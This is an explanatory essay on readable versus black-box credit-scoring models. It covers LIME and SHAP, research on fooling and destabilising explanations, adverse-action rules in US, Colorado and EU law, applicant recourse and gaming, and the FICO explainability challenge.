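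Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses only those two can look, judging by its scores, as if it used race. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions", not "explanations".

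Opaque models also make mistakes in the data harder to notice. In slides titled *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin counts 137 facts that staff enter by hand for each COMPAS survey. If they get 1% of the entries wrong, 75% of surveys contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^137). One prisoner, Glenn Rodriguez, was denied parole because of a miscalculated score. The HELOC scorecard uses only three facts about an applicant, so the same error rate would affect 3% of applicants. This advantage comes from having few inputs, and a logistic regression with 137 inputs would do no better than COMPAS. A readable model also lets an applicant or loan officer see which facts counted and check them. Rudin adds that with an explained black box, the analyst has two models to troubleshoot.

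The loan officer also needs to know what the model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A loan officer may learn that an applicant starts a better-paid job next month. If the model is opaque, the officer can't tell whether it already accounts for this or how much to adjust the risk estimate.

Finally, a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to simplify its opaque model, because it could lose its business to a short public rule list. Rudin reports that a three-rule CORELS list, which uses age, sex and earlier offences, predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS in data from Florida. The company that sells COMPAS doesn't suffer when a wrong score keeps someone in prison. The problem is smaller for a bank that builds its own model, since the bank pays for every default it fails to predict.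 But its wrong refusals stay hidden, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Companies also defend secrecy as a way to stop people from gaming the score. Rudin replies that a well-designed credit score should improve only when the borrower becomes more creditworthy. She proposes that regulators forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal is that regulators make organisations report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Both proposals rest on her claim that readable models need not be less accurate, which depends on evidence about particular kinds of data.

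### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME imitates the black box in the neighbourhood of one applicant. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*:

1. The program makes up many applicants by adding random noise to the real applicant's values.
2. It asks the black box for a prediction for each of them.
3. It gives more weight to the made-up applicants who are closer to the real one.
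4. It fits a linear formula with few inputs to the predictions, and the weights in this formula are the explanation.

Formally, the program picks the formula g that minimises Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g). Here f is the black box, x′ is a made-up applicant, π(x′) is a weight based on how close x′ is to the real applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty for each input g uses.

For the 100 borrowers, the black box again predicts each group's default rate, and the program has to explain the black box's 70% prediction for a borrower with both U and M. Two yes/no facts allow only four kinds of applicant. Suppose an applicant who differs from the borrower in one fact gets half the borrower's weight, and one who differs in both gets a quarter. Without a complexity penalty, the best formula adds 0.44 for M and 0.14 for U, and puts the borrower's risk at 71%.

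The weights depend on how wide the neighbourhood is. They are 0.46 and 0.16 if all four applicants count equally, and approach 0.40 and 0.10 if the distant ones count for almost nothing. The data don't determine the right width, so the user has to choose one or accept the software's default. With many inputs, the made-up applicants are also a random sample, so two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two measures of this instability and applies them to a credit-risk model.

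### Shapley values for one borrower

SHAP uses an idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the team consists of the borrower's facts, and they share the difference between the borrower's risk and the average risk, 0.70 − 0.32 = 0.38. The program reveals the facts one at a time, notes how much the expected risk changes at each step, and averages the changes over all possible orders. For an input j among d inputs, the formula is

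Φ_j = Σ_J [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ j) − v(J) ],

where J runs over every set of other inputs and v(J) is the expected risk when the program knows only the inputs in J. With two inputs there are two orders, and each gets a weight of one half.

There are two common ways to calculate v. One is to condition on the data, by averaging the risk of the borrowers who share the known fact. The other treats the inputs as independent and weights each possible value of the unknown fact by its frequency among all 100 borrowers. If only M is known, the 50% frequency of high card use gives 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.65. If only U is known, the 30% frequency of missed payments gives 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.42.

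| What the program knows | Expected risk, conditioning on the data | Expected risk, inputs as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| M | 0.667 | 0.650 |
| U | 0.460 | 0.420 |
| U and M | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| **Shapley value of M** | **+0.293** | **+0.305** |
| **Shapley value of U** | **+0.087** | **+0.075** |

In the first column, revealing M first raises the risk by 0.347, and U then adds 0.033. Revealing U first adds 0.140, and M then adds 0.240. The average for M is (0.347 + 0.240) / 2 = 0.293, and for U it is 0.087. The second column works the same way. Both pairs of values add to 0.38.

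The two columns differ because the facts are related. Two thirds of the borrowers who missed a payment also have high card use, compared with half of all borrowers. Both columns are exact and correctly calculated, so higher fidelity wouldn't help us choose between them. Treating the facts as independent shows how the model reacts to each one, while conditioning also gives a fact credit for what it reveals about the others.

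For example, a black box could ignore card use (U) and assign a risk of 66.7% to everyone with a missed payment (M) and 17.1% to everyone else. If the explanation program treats inputs as independent, it gives U a value of 0 and M a value of +0.347. If it conditions on the data, it gives U +0.025, because borrowers with high card use are more likely to have missed a payment. An applicant would then be told that card use raised their risk, although the model doesn't use it. Rudin's COMPAS example has the same problem.

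The other convention also has a drawback. To separate related inputs, the program has to run the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's predictions for such people are unreliable. A lender that reports Shapley values should therefore say which convention it uses, because outsiders can't check the numbers without knowing it.

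Neither convention shows the borrower how the risk would change if a fact changed. Without the high card use, the model would put this borrower's risk at 60%, a fall of 0.10, which is more than either convention's value for U. Without the missed payment, the risk would fall by 0.40, which is also more than either convention's value for M.

### Deliberate deception

Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could exploit those unlikely combinations. They trained a random forest to tell real people from the made-up ones that LIME and SHAP generate. Then they built a classifier that discriminates against real people but applies a harmless rule to made-up ones. LIME and SHAP test the classifier mostly on made-up people, so their explanations describe the harmless rule.

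One test used German credit data on 1,000 loan applicants. The discriminating rule used only gender, and the harmless rule used only the loan rate as a share of income. LIME ranked the loan rate as the most important input for 91% of the test applicants, and SHAP did so for 85%. The classifier that fooled LIME matched the discriminating rule's decision for every test applicant. The one that fooled SHAP matched it for 80%, so it kept only part of the discrimination. On data about US defendants, where the discriminating rule used only race, the attack on LIME succeeded for all test cases and the attack on SHAP for 84%.

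A lender has to mount this attack deliberately, and whether it works depends on how well the random forest tells made-up people from real ones. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. A regulator could also catch this lender without any explanation, by comparing approval rates for men and women, because the lender's rule used only gender. Still, the experiment shows that a clean LIME or SHAP report cannot clear a lender that has a motive to cheat.

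### Disagreement between methods

Explanations can also conflict when everyone is honest. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One data scientist described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

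The researchers then compared six explanation methods on several datasets. They measured, for example, how many of the top inputs two methods share and whether the methods agree on the direction of those inputs' effects. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 inputs, than on the data about defendants, which has seven. Disagreement was similar or stronger for a neural network compared with logistic regression. For the neural network on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite order for some people.

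In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The study had about 25 participants, and the researchers chose the examples to show different levels of agreement, so it is weak evidence of how often explanations conflict at work. It is better evidence that users have no agreed way to resolve these conflicts.

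Some of this disagreement is to be expected. Gradient methods, for example, measure how steeply the prediction changes near the applicant, while SHAP measures the distance from an average. Two methods can give different answers and both be correct about what they measure, but a loan officer still needs one list of reasons. The officer can't rely on a method's reputation either, because no method did best in every setting in the tests on tabular data in *AGOP-IxG* (2026).

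### Rare defaults and unstable explanations

Lenders usually have few defaulters to learn from. In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) tested how this affects explanations. They used UK home mortgages from 2016 to 2020 to create datasets with progressively fewer defaults. LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable as defaults became rarer, and two public credit datasets gave similar results.

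Ballegeer and colleagues extended the test to more kinds of model and four credit datasets. They varied the default rate in the training data between 1% and 30%, retrained each model 25 times at each rate on new random samples, and compared how important each input was across the 25 versions. They also tried models that minimise the money lost, counting each default as a loss of 75% of the loan amount, so large loans matter more. These models saved money, but their explanations were significantly less stable, especially when defaults were rare.

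Related inputs make this worse. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 30 models on artificial data with two groups of five closely correlated inputs. When both outcomes were equally common, the order of importance was unstable for 7 of the 20 pairs of inputs within the groups. With one positive case for every five negative ones, it was unstable for all 20. In a real credit file, the number of late payments and the time since the last one could easily be such a pair.

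*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examined many versions of a boosted-tree model of card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept their ranks from one version to the next, but the ranks of those in the middle changed. If a lender gives an applicant the top four reasons, the first is probably stable, but the fourth may depend on which version of the model the lender used.

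The same issue arises with customer data in marketing. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores how stable explanations are, with higher scores for more stable ones. Across four tree-based models, LIME scored 0.80 to 0.83 on telecom customer churn data and 0.64 to 0.79 on German credit data. SHAP scored higher than LIME throughout.

Two further results from 2026 are more reassuring, at least about rankings. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that adding artificial defaulters to the training data, a common remedy for rare defaults, distorted the risk estimates on German credit data but hardly changed SHAP's ranking of the inputs. The rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.96. However, that ranking averages over all applicants, so it could hide changes for individuals. Bad risks are also not rare in these data, at 30% of applicants.

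*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations change when an analyst replaces numbers with ranges, as a rule learner requires. The ranking of the inputs barely changed, and the top three stayed the same. But the sizes of the SHAP values changed by up to 59 times the method's own random noise, even though the model's accuracy on new data was unchanged. The choice of ranges therefore makes little difference to a shortlist of important inputs, but it might determine whether a lender tells an applicant that age mattered "a little" or "a lot".

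Most of these studies retrain the model, so some of the instability comes from the model rather than the explanation. Readable models are unstable too. For example, CORELS could easily choose a different first rule on another sample of borrowers. But each version of the rule list shows exactly what it uses, so the reason an applicant hears is true of the model that refused them.

### Can an explanation reveal a wrong decision?

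An applicant who believes a refusal is mistaken needs evidence against it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine whether post-hoc explanations can supply that evidence. They count a refusal as wrong if the applicant's true risk, given the facts the lender uses, is below the lender's own cut-off.

Explanations look useful here because they can clash with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues work through three such clashes:

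- A counterfactual explanation describes a very similar applicant who would have got the loan. If the two deserve the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval.
- LIME may indicate that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval. The risk estimates near this applicant are then off somewhere, but they may still be on the correct side of the cut-off.
- An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees the model's decision for similar applicants. It may imply refusal for people whose circumstances clearly justify a loan. Some of those people are then victims of a mistake, but this applicant need not be one of them.

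So even if the applicant's common sense is right, the clash only proves that the model has an error somewhere nearby, and most models have errors somewhere. Common sense is also sometimes wrong, since a very high income may come from irregular self-employment and carry more risk.

The same reasoning limits readable models. The rule set in the first section that ignores debt for people with six accounts looks odd to any reader, but that doesn't show the model was wrong to refuse somebody with nine accounts and heavy debts. Readability makes such faults easier to find, but the applicant still has to connect the fault to their own case.

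Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision. One is a wrong fact whose correction would change the outcome, such as a court record that belongs to another person with the same name. To use it, applicants need to know what the lender recorded and be able to try other values in the model. A published scorecard lets them try other values, since they can redo the sum themselves. A second kind is relevant information that the model never considers.

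The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender's training procedure could just as well have produced any of 100 models, and 30 of them would approve an applicant whom the other 70 would refuse. A model picked at random from these has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant, whichever decision is correct. A refusal may still be right, but the lender has reason to review it. This check doesn't require explaining any single model, and it applies equally to readable ones. A lender with a pool of similar scorecards, such as the pool FasterRisk produces, can directly count how many would approve the applicant.

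Applicants may also misread an accurate explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites an argument by Grote and Paulo that interpreting algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which lenders cannot expect laypeople to have.

### Exact explanations for trees

Defenders of black boxes can answer some of these criticisms. Many lenders' black boxes would be boosted trees, and TreeSHAP can calculate exact Shapley values for these by working through the branches. The calculation has no random noise, so two runs on the same applicant give the same result. One version also avoids the made-up applicants that Slack and colleagues exploited. TreeSHAP does need access to the trees, which an outside auditor may not have.

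Exact SHAP values still depend on a choice of convention. This version of TreeSHAP handles an unknown input by averaging the branches below that question in proportion to the training customers in each. As a result, two trees that give the same prediction for every possible borrower can get different SHAP values. For example, two trees can both separate the four groups of borrowers perfectly but start with different questions. If the first question is about missed payments, the borrower with both U and M gets +0.313 for M and +0.067 for U. If it is about card use, the values are +0.285 and +0.095. Lenders can avoid this by choosing the version that treats inputs as independent, which gives +0.305 and +0.075 for both trees, but that version brings back the unlikely combinations of inputs.

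Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation of one applicant's prediction informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that the prediction alone leaves possible. They prove that SHAP values that treat inputs as independent, even when calculated exactly, are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. One applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average prediction and its predictions for people who share at least one exact input value with that applicant. A very deep tree can have end points so small that its predictions for everyone else could be anything without changing these SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited.

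The theorem is a weaker objection to black boxes than it sounds. It assumes inputs that vary continuously, and lenders normally limit the depth of their trees. It also covers additive models whose curves can have any number of steps, even though SHAP reproduces the curves' contributions for the applicant exactly. Applicants and auditors learn more from an explanation if they also know how complex the model can be.

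### Constraints, developers and hard cases

A monotonic constraint is one way to give them such knowledge. It lets predicted risk move in only one direction as an input rises, so that, for example, risk never falls as the number of late payments grows. This guarantee covers every applicant, whereas a LIME weight describes only one neighbourhood. The constraint also rules out some of the absurd results that upset applicants. Rudin places these lightly constrained models between black boxes and fully transparent ones. An auditor knows the direction of each constrained effect but not its size, and still can't see how inputs combine. The constraint is a mistake where the true relation changes direction, as it may for very high incomes.

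Another reply is that critics judge explanations by the wrong use. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats them as one signal among several for people who test and debug models, and trains models so that different explanation methods agree more. Agreement makes a developer's work easier, although two methods can agree and both mislead. Developers can tolerate some errors because they can check the results. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), a lender's developer trains a black box, uses SHAP to rank its inputs, and then trains a readable model, such as an explainable boosting machine, on the top ones. If SHAP ranked an input too low, the readable model will do worse on held-out customers, and the developer can try again. Applicants never receive the SHAP values. Rudin does not object to this use, since she accepts black boxes as a way to learn what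 performance is possible.

The hardest cases for her are those in which the readable model isn't good enough. She writes that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a full black box, but *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* reports a case in which a readable model fell short. On card-default data from Taiwan, logistic regression had an AUC 0.057 lower than a combined model that adds a boosted-tree correction to a logistic scorecard. For each borrower, the combined model reports how much of the prediction comes from the scorecard, and TreeSHAP explains only the correction.

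This confines the opaque part but doesn't remove it. The scorecard supplied at least 90% of the prediction for only 6.3% of the Taiwanese borrowers. In survey data from four East African countries, used to predict who has a bank account, the correction dominated 18 percentage points more often for rural people than for urban ones, and 32 points more often for people with little schooling. The people with the least experience of banks would thus get the weakest explanations. The Taiwanese result also covers only one kind of readable model, logistic regression. An additive model might close most of the 0.057 gap between logistic regression and the combined model.

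## How does each kind of model give reasons to a refused applicant?

A lender in the United States must give a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, whether it estimated the risk with a scorecard or boosted trees. European law gives applicants a broader but vaguer right to an explanation. Neither US nor European law prescribes a kind of model, so in practice the models differ in how they produce reasons and how much those reasons help the applicant.

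### What US lenders must say

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to explain refusals. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them, according to the passage of Regulation B in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The reasons must be the principal ones. The lender can't say only that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards, according to the text of the regulation on BankersOnline, a forum for bank compliance staff.

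The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets these rules in an official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, because its link to creditworthiness is unclear.
- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
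- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".
- If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

In a 2022 circular, summarised by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB said that lenders using complex algorithms, including machine learning, still had to give specific reasons, even if they couldn't understand their own models. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest phrase on a sample form if it didn't match the real reason. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the bureau withdrew 67 documents in the same notice without questioning the content of any of them. Lenders still have the same duty under the Act and Regulation B, but they no longer have the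 bureau's guidance on how it applies to complex models.

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners called *Super Intelligence*, the US government's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that it mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. Separate guidance on model risk covers ordinary scoring models, readable or not. When it issued that guidance, the OCC (2026) rescinded its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

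Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's AI framework for banks ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no enforceable standards and leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged. Regulation B already requires banks to give reasons for a refusal, so the dispute is about how closely examiners will check those reasons.

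### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation and notes that the new law drops the requirement for impact assessments. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to any technology that computes a score, ranking or prediction from personal data, if the output materially influences a decision about, for example, a loan. It can therefore cover a five-line scorecard in a lender's software as well as boosted trees. It excludes advertising and marketing.

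Colorado's bill gives the lender 30 days after a refusal to describe in plain language the decision and the role the technology played. The lender must also explain how to obtain further details, such as the system's name and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. The applicant can correct wrong data, though not a score or prediction, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be able to learn the principal factors behind the output. The bill doesn't require the lender to give those factors to the applicant, so the requirement to give reasons in the letter still comes from Regulation B. A federal notice can satisfy both laws if it also contains what Colorado requires. A lender can withhold trade secrets but must tell the applicant when it does.

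In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, for at least twelve months to comply. The state had offered only a non-binding promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that also cover decisions about existing loans and define when a company can decline a human review.

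### What EU lenders must explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak.

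The Court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. So a lender could not satisfy the law just by sending an applicant the 42-input equation of Lumadjeng and colleagues. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell people how far changes in their data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

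The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, which triggers requirements such as human oversight and instructions that help the lender interpret the output. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the *National Law Review*'s "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

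### One applicant, three models

We can compare the models using the 100 invented borrowers from the earlier sections. The lender now records a short credit history (H) as well as a recent missed payment (M) and high card use (U). It refuses anyone whose risk is above 30%.

| Facts | Borrowers | Default rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, U and H | 10 | 80% | Refuse |
| M and U | 10 | 60% | Refuse |
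| M and H | 5 | 60% | Refuse |
| M only | 5 | 60% | Refuse |
| U and H | 20 | 40% | Refuse |
| U only | 10 | 10% | Approve |
| H only | 20 | 10% | Approve |
| None | 20 | 5% | Approve |

A new applicant has all three facts. The three models below make the same decision for every group in the table, so any difference in the reasons comes from the form of the model.

The first rule in the rule list refuses people with a missed payment (67% risk), and the second refuses those with high card use and a short history (40%). Everyone else has an 8% risk. The applicant matches the first rule, so the reason for refusal is the missed payment.

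The scorecard adds 10 points for a missed payment, 6 for a short credit history and 5 for high card use, and the lender refuses anyone with 10 or more. An applicant with all three has 21 points. Because all three raised the score, the lender needs a reference to decide which added unusually many points. The CFPB accepts the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed, as well as any method that gives substantially similar results.

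The 100 borrowers average 3.0 points for missed payments, 3.3 for short history and 2.5 for card use. The applicant exceeds these averages by 7.0, 2.7 and 2.5 points. Thirty of the borrowers only just passed, with totals of 5 or 6 points; 10 of them have high card use and 20 have a short history. Their averages are 0, 4.0 and 1.7, which the applicant exceeds by 10.0, 2.0 and 3.3. The lender may compare the applicant with either group. If it prints two reasons, the first is missed payments in both cases, and the second is short history when the comparison is with all borrowers and card use when it is with those who only just passed.

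**Boosted trees.** Suppose the trees reproduce the eight default rates exactly. The lender can rank the three facts by their Shapley values, which divide the gap between the applicant's risk and a baseline risk among the facts. The average risk of all borrowers is 32%, which is 48 percentage points below the applicant's. With that baseline, if the program treats the inputs as independent, the missed payment gets 31.2 points, card use 9.2 and short history 7.7. If the baseline is instead the 30 borrowers who only just passed, all of whom have a 10% risk, the values are 45.0, 16.7 and 8.3. If it is the 20 borrowers with none of the three facts, card use and short history tie at 13.3.

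| Model and reference | First reason | Second reason | Third reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | Missed payment | | |
| Scorecard, all applicants | Missed payment | Short history | High card use |
| Scorecard, just passed | Missed payment | High card use | Short history |
| Boosted trees, all applicants | Missed payment | High card use | Short history |
| Boosted trees, just passed | Missed payment | High card use | Short history |

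The methods for scorecards and trees are similar, because both can be Shapley calculations. In an additive model, where each fact contributes its own amount s, the Shapley value of a fact is s minus the average of s over the reference group, if the program treats the inputs as independent. The CFPB's method for scorecards is therefore a Shapley calculation that a clerk can do by subtraction. With trees, the lender needs software and must also choose how to handle related inputs. If it conditions on the data, it can name a fact that the model ignores, as in the previous section, although Regulation B requires lenders to give the factors actually scored. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation, describes how lenders can validate a particular explanation technique in the setting where they use it.

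A simple model can also give an accurate reason that tells the applicant very little, such as the external risk estimate in the HELOC scorecard from the first section. If that estimate is a credit score from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to up to four key factors behind the score, or five if one is the number of inquiries. The CFPB does not accept those factors in place of the lender's own reasons.

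### Why the rule that fired can be a poor reason

The reason a rule list gives depends on the order of its lines. Suppose the lender puts the line about card use and short history first and the line about missed payments second. The list still refuses the same 50 borrowers, but this applicant's reason is now card use and short history instead of missed payments. The two reasons have nothing in common, and each is true of the list that produced it. Chen and Rudin's falling rule lists would not allow this order, because the risk would rise from 53% on the first line to 60% on the second. Falling rule lists set the order for all borrowers, but the first matching line isn't necessarily the most important one for this applicant.

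A line with two conditions can also mislead. If the lender writes only "length of credit history", the applicant may conclude that nobody with a short history gets a loan, but the lender approves the 20 borrowers whose only problem is a short history. Listing both facts is better, but the applicant still can't tell that they count only together. Regulation B does not require the lender to say so.

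It is even harder to give reasons to an applicant refused by the last line. A lender could write the same policy as two approval rules, one for people with no missed payment and low card use and one for people with no missed payment and a long history, and refuse everyone else. The line that refuses the applicant then has no condition, so the lender has to work out the reasons from the approval rules the applicant failed to meet.

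A rule may also depend on something the applicant cannot change, such as a missed payment or a credit history shorter than ten years. The reason is still accurate, and the law requires the lender to give it, but the applicant can only wait.

A rule set avoids the problem of order because the lender can report every rule the applicant meets. In this example, those are "missed payment" and "high card use and short history", which together cover all three facts. A lender with a rule list can also check the remaining rules after the decision, provided it labels these as further obstacles rather than as reasons for this refusal.

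### What would change the outcome

To be approved, the applicant has to wait until the missed payment is no longer recent and also pay down the card or build up a longer history. If only the missed payment drops off their record, the second line of the rule list refuses them for card use and short history. If they only pay down the card, the first line still refuses them. These requirements are the same for all three models, since they make the same decisions, but the applicant could not learn them from any ranking in the table above. With the first rule list, the applicant might wait a year and then be refused for card use, which the first letter never mentioned.

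Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat such advice as a separate calculation. Among the changes that a person can actually make, the program looks for the cheapest one that brings the risk below the cut-off:

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to risk(x′) ≤ cut-off, where x is the applicant's present record and x′ a record they could reach.

Their method covers linear models, including scorecards, and can also prove that an applicant has no way to get approved. On a small scorecard, the applicant can work out by hand which changes would lead to approval. Taking 10 points off a score of 21 leaves 11, which is still a refusal, but taking off another 5 leaves 6, which is an approval. A lender with boosted trees has to search for such changes by running the model on altered records. With 20 inputs and five possible values each, there are about 95 trillion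 combinations, so the lender needs an algorithm that skips most of them.

This kind of advice is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In the US, Regulation B requires lenders only to give reasons. Many applicants would find the advice discouraging, because only the 20 of the 50 refused borrowers without a missed payment could get a loan by paying down their card, and the other 30 would have to wait.

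Advice can also go out of date. A lender that retrains its model every quarter may move the cut-off for card use before the applicant comes back, and Regulation B doesn't require it to honour the old one. Following the advice also doesn't necessarily make the applicant a safer borrower, because the advice describes the model rather than the borrower's risk.

### Do published rules invite gaming?

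In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016) built a formal model of the gaming that lenders fear. The lender publishes a rule f, which equals 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. An applicant with record x then changes it to the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of the change, measured against the value of the loan. People who already qualify do nothing, and those far from qualifying give up. The ones just below the line change their record if this costs less than the loan is worth.

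Suppose the 20 borrowers with high card use and a short history learn the rule and move their card debt to a lender that doesn't report to credit bureaus. Their recorded card use falls, but 40% of them still default. The lender using the rule now approves 70 people instead of 50, and 12 default instead of 4, so the default rate among its customers rises from 8% to 17%.

If the lender expects applicants to change their records to meet the rule, it can make the rule stricter, for example by treating card use above 50% as high when the real danger starts at 70%. But honest borrowers at 60% then have to lower their card use or lose the loan. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt, 2019) examines this burden on qualified people.

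Some applicants' responses, however, are real improvements, and Rudin's answer to the gaming objection relies on them. If the same 20 borrowers pay off their card debt and their default rate falls to 10%, the rate for people with only a short history, the lender approves 70 people and 6 default, or 8.6%. It has gained 20 customers at almost the old level of risk. Whether Rudin's answer holds depends on whether paying off the debt actually lowers the risk of default, which the lender's table of past customers doesn't settle. People with low card use default less often, but that may be because they have steadier incomes, in which case paying off the card would change little.

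*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) models people who divide their effort between real improvement and gaming, and an evaluator who chooses how to score the results. In this model, whenever some reasonable scoring method can induce a given kind of effort, a linear one can too. Under the model's assumptions, a lender that wants to reward real improvement doesn't need a black box to do so.

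Short rule lists are the easiest to game, because changing one fact can flip the decision. A tree ensemble with 30 inputs often spreads the effect over several related facts, so hiding one of them may not be enough to change the decision. Scorecards are in between. In the HELOC scorecard, an applicant who waits until the latest credit inquiry is a month old loses 2 risk points. For the applicant with 8 points in the first section, this would lower the estimated chance of default from 75.5% to about 59%. Waiting may show that the person is not desperate for credit, or only that they know how the scorecard assigns points.

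The objection that applicants could game the model is strongest against publishing the whole model, including its cut-offs. The notice that US law requires reveals much less, since a lender can write "credit card use" without saying how much is too much. That protects the lender from gaming, but a borrower who is willing to pay off the debt has to guess how much to pay.

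## Do simple rules lose accuracy in lending decisions?

Short rules lose some accuracy in lending, while larger readable models can come close to the best black boxes. The best-known evidence comes from the HELOC dataset, where one or two rules classify about 71% of borrowers correctly, an additive model about 74% and a neural network about 75%. The additive model is a different kind of model from the rules, although both kinds won prizes in the same competition. On other loan data, black boxes have a clearer lead over logistic regression, but the largest recent comparison did not test rule lists.

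### The FICO challenge

FICO (2018) announced its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in April 2018, with partners such as MIT and Oxford. Entrants had to predict whether customers could repay credit lines of up to $150,000, according to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*. These were home-equity lines of credit, which work like a credit card secured on the borrower's house.

*Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) describes data on 10,459 people who received a credit line between March 2000 and March 2002, with 23 facts about each person. FICO labelled a borrower a bad risk if they had fallen 90 days behind on payments at least once in the 24 months after opening the account. This group included 5,459 people, or 52%, so a model that called everyone a bad risk would be 52% accurate. Default is much rarer among borrowers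 in general, so FICO must have chosen the sample to contain about equal numbers of good and bad risks.

FICO's competition required entrants to explain their model as a whole and each of its predictions, and the predicted risk had to move in only one direction as certain inputs rose (Chen, Lin and colleagues, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, 2018). FICO did not ask for a readable model. The team, based mainly at Duke University, wondered whether the company would want one, since it might prefer to keep its formula secret. Most entrants trained black boxes and explained them afterwards, according to the team's later paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021).

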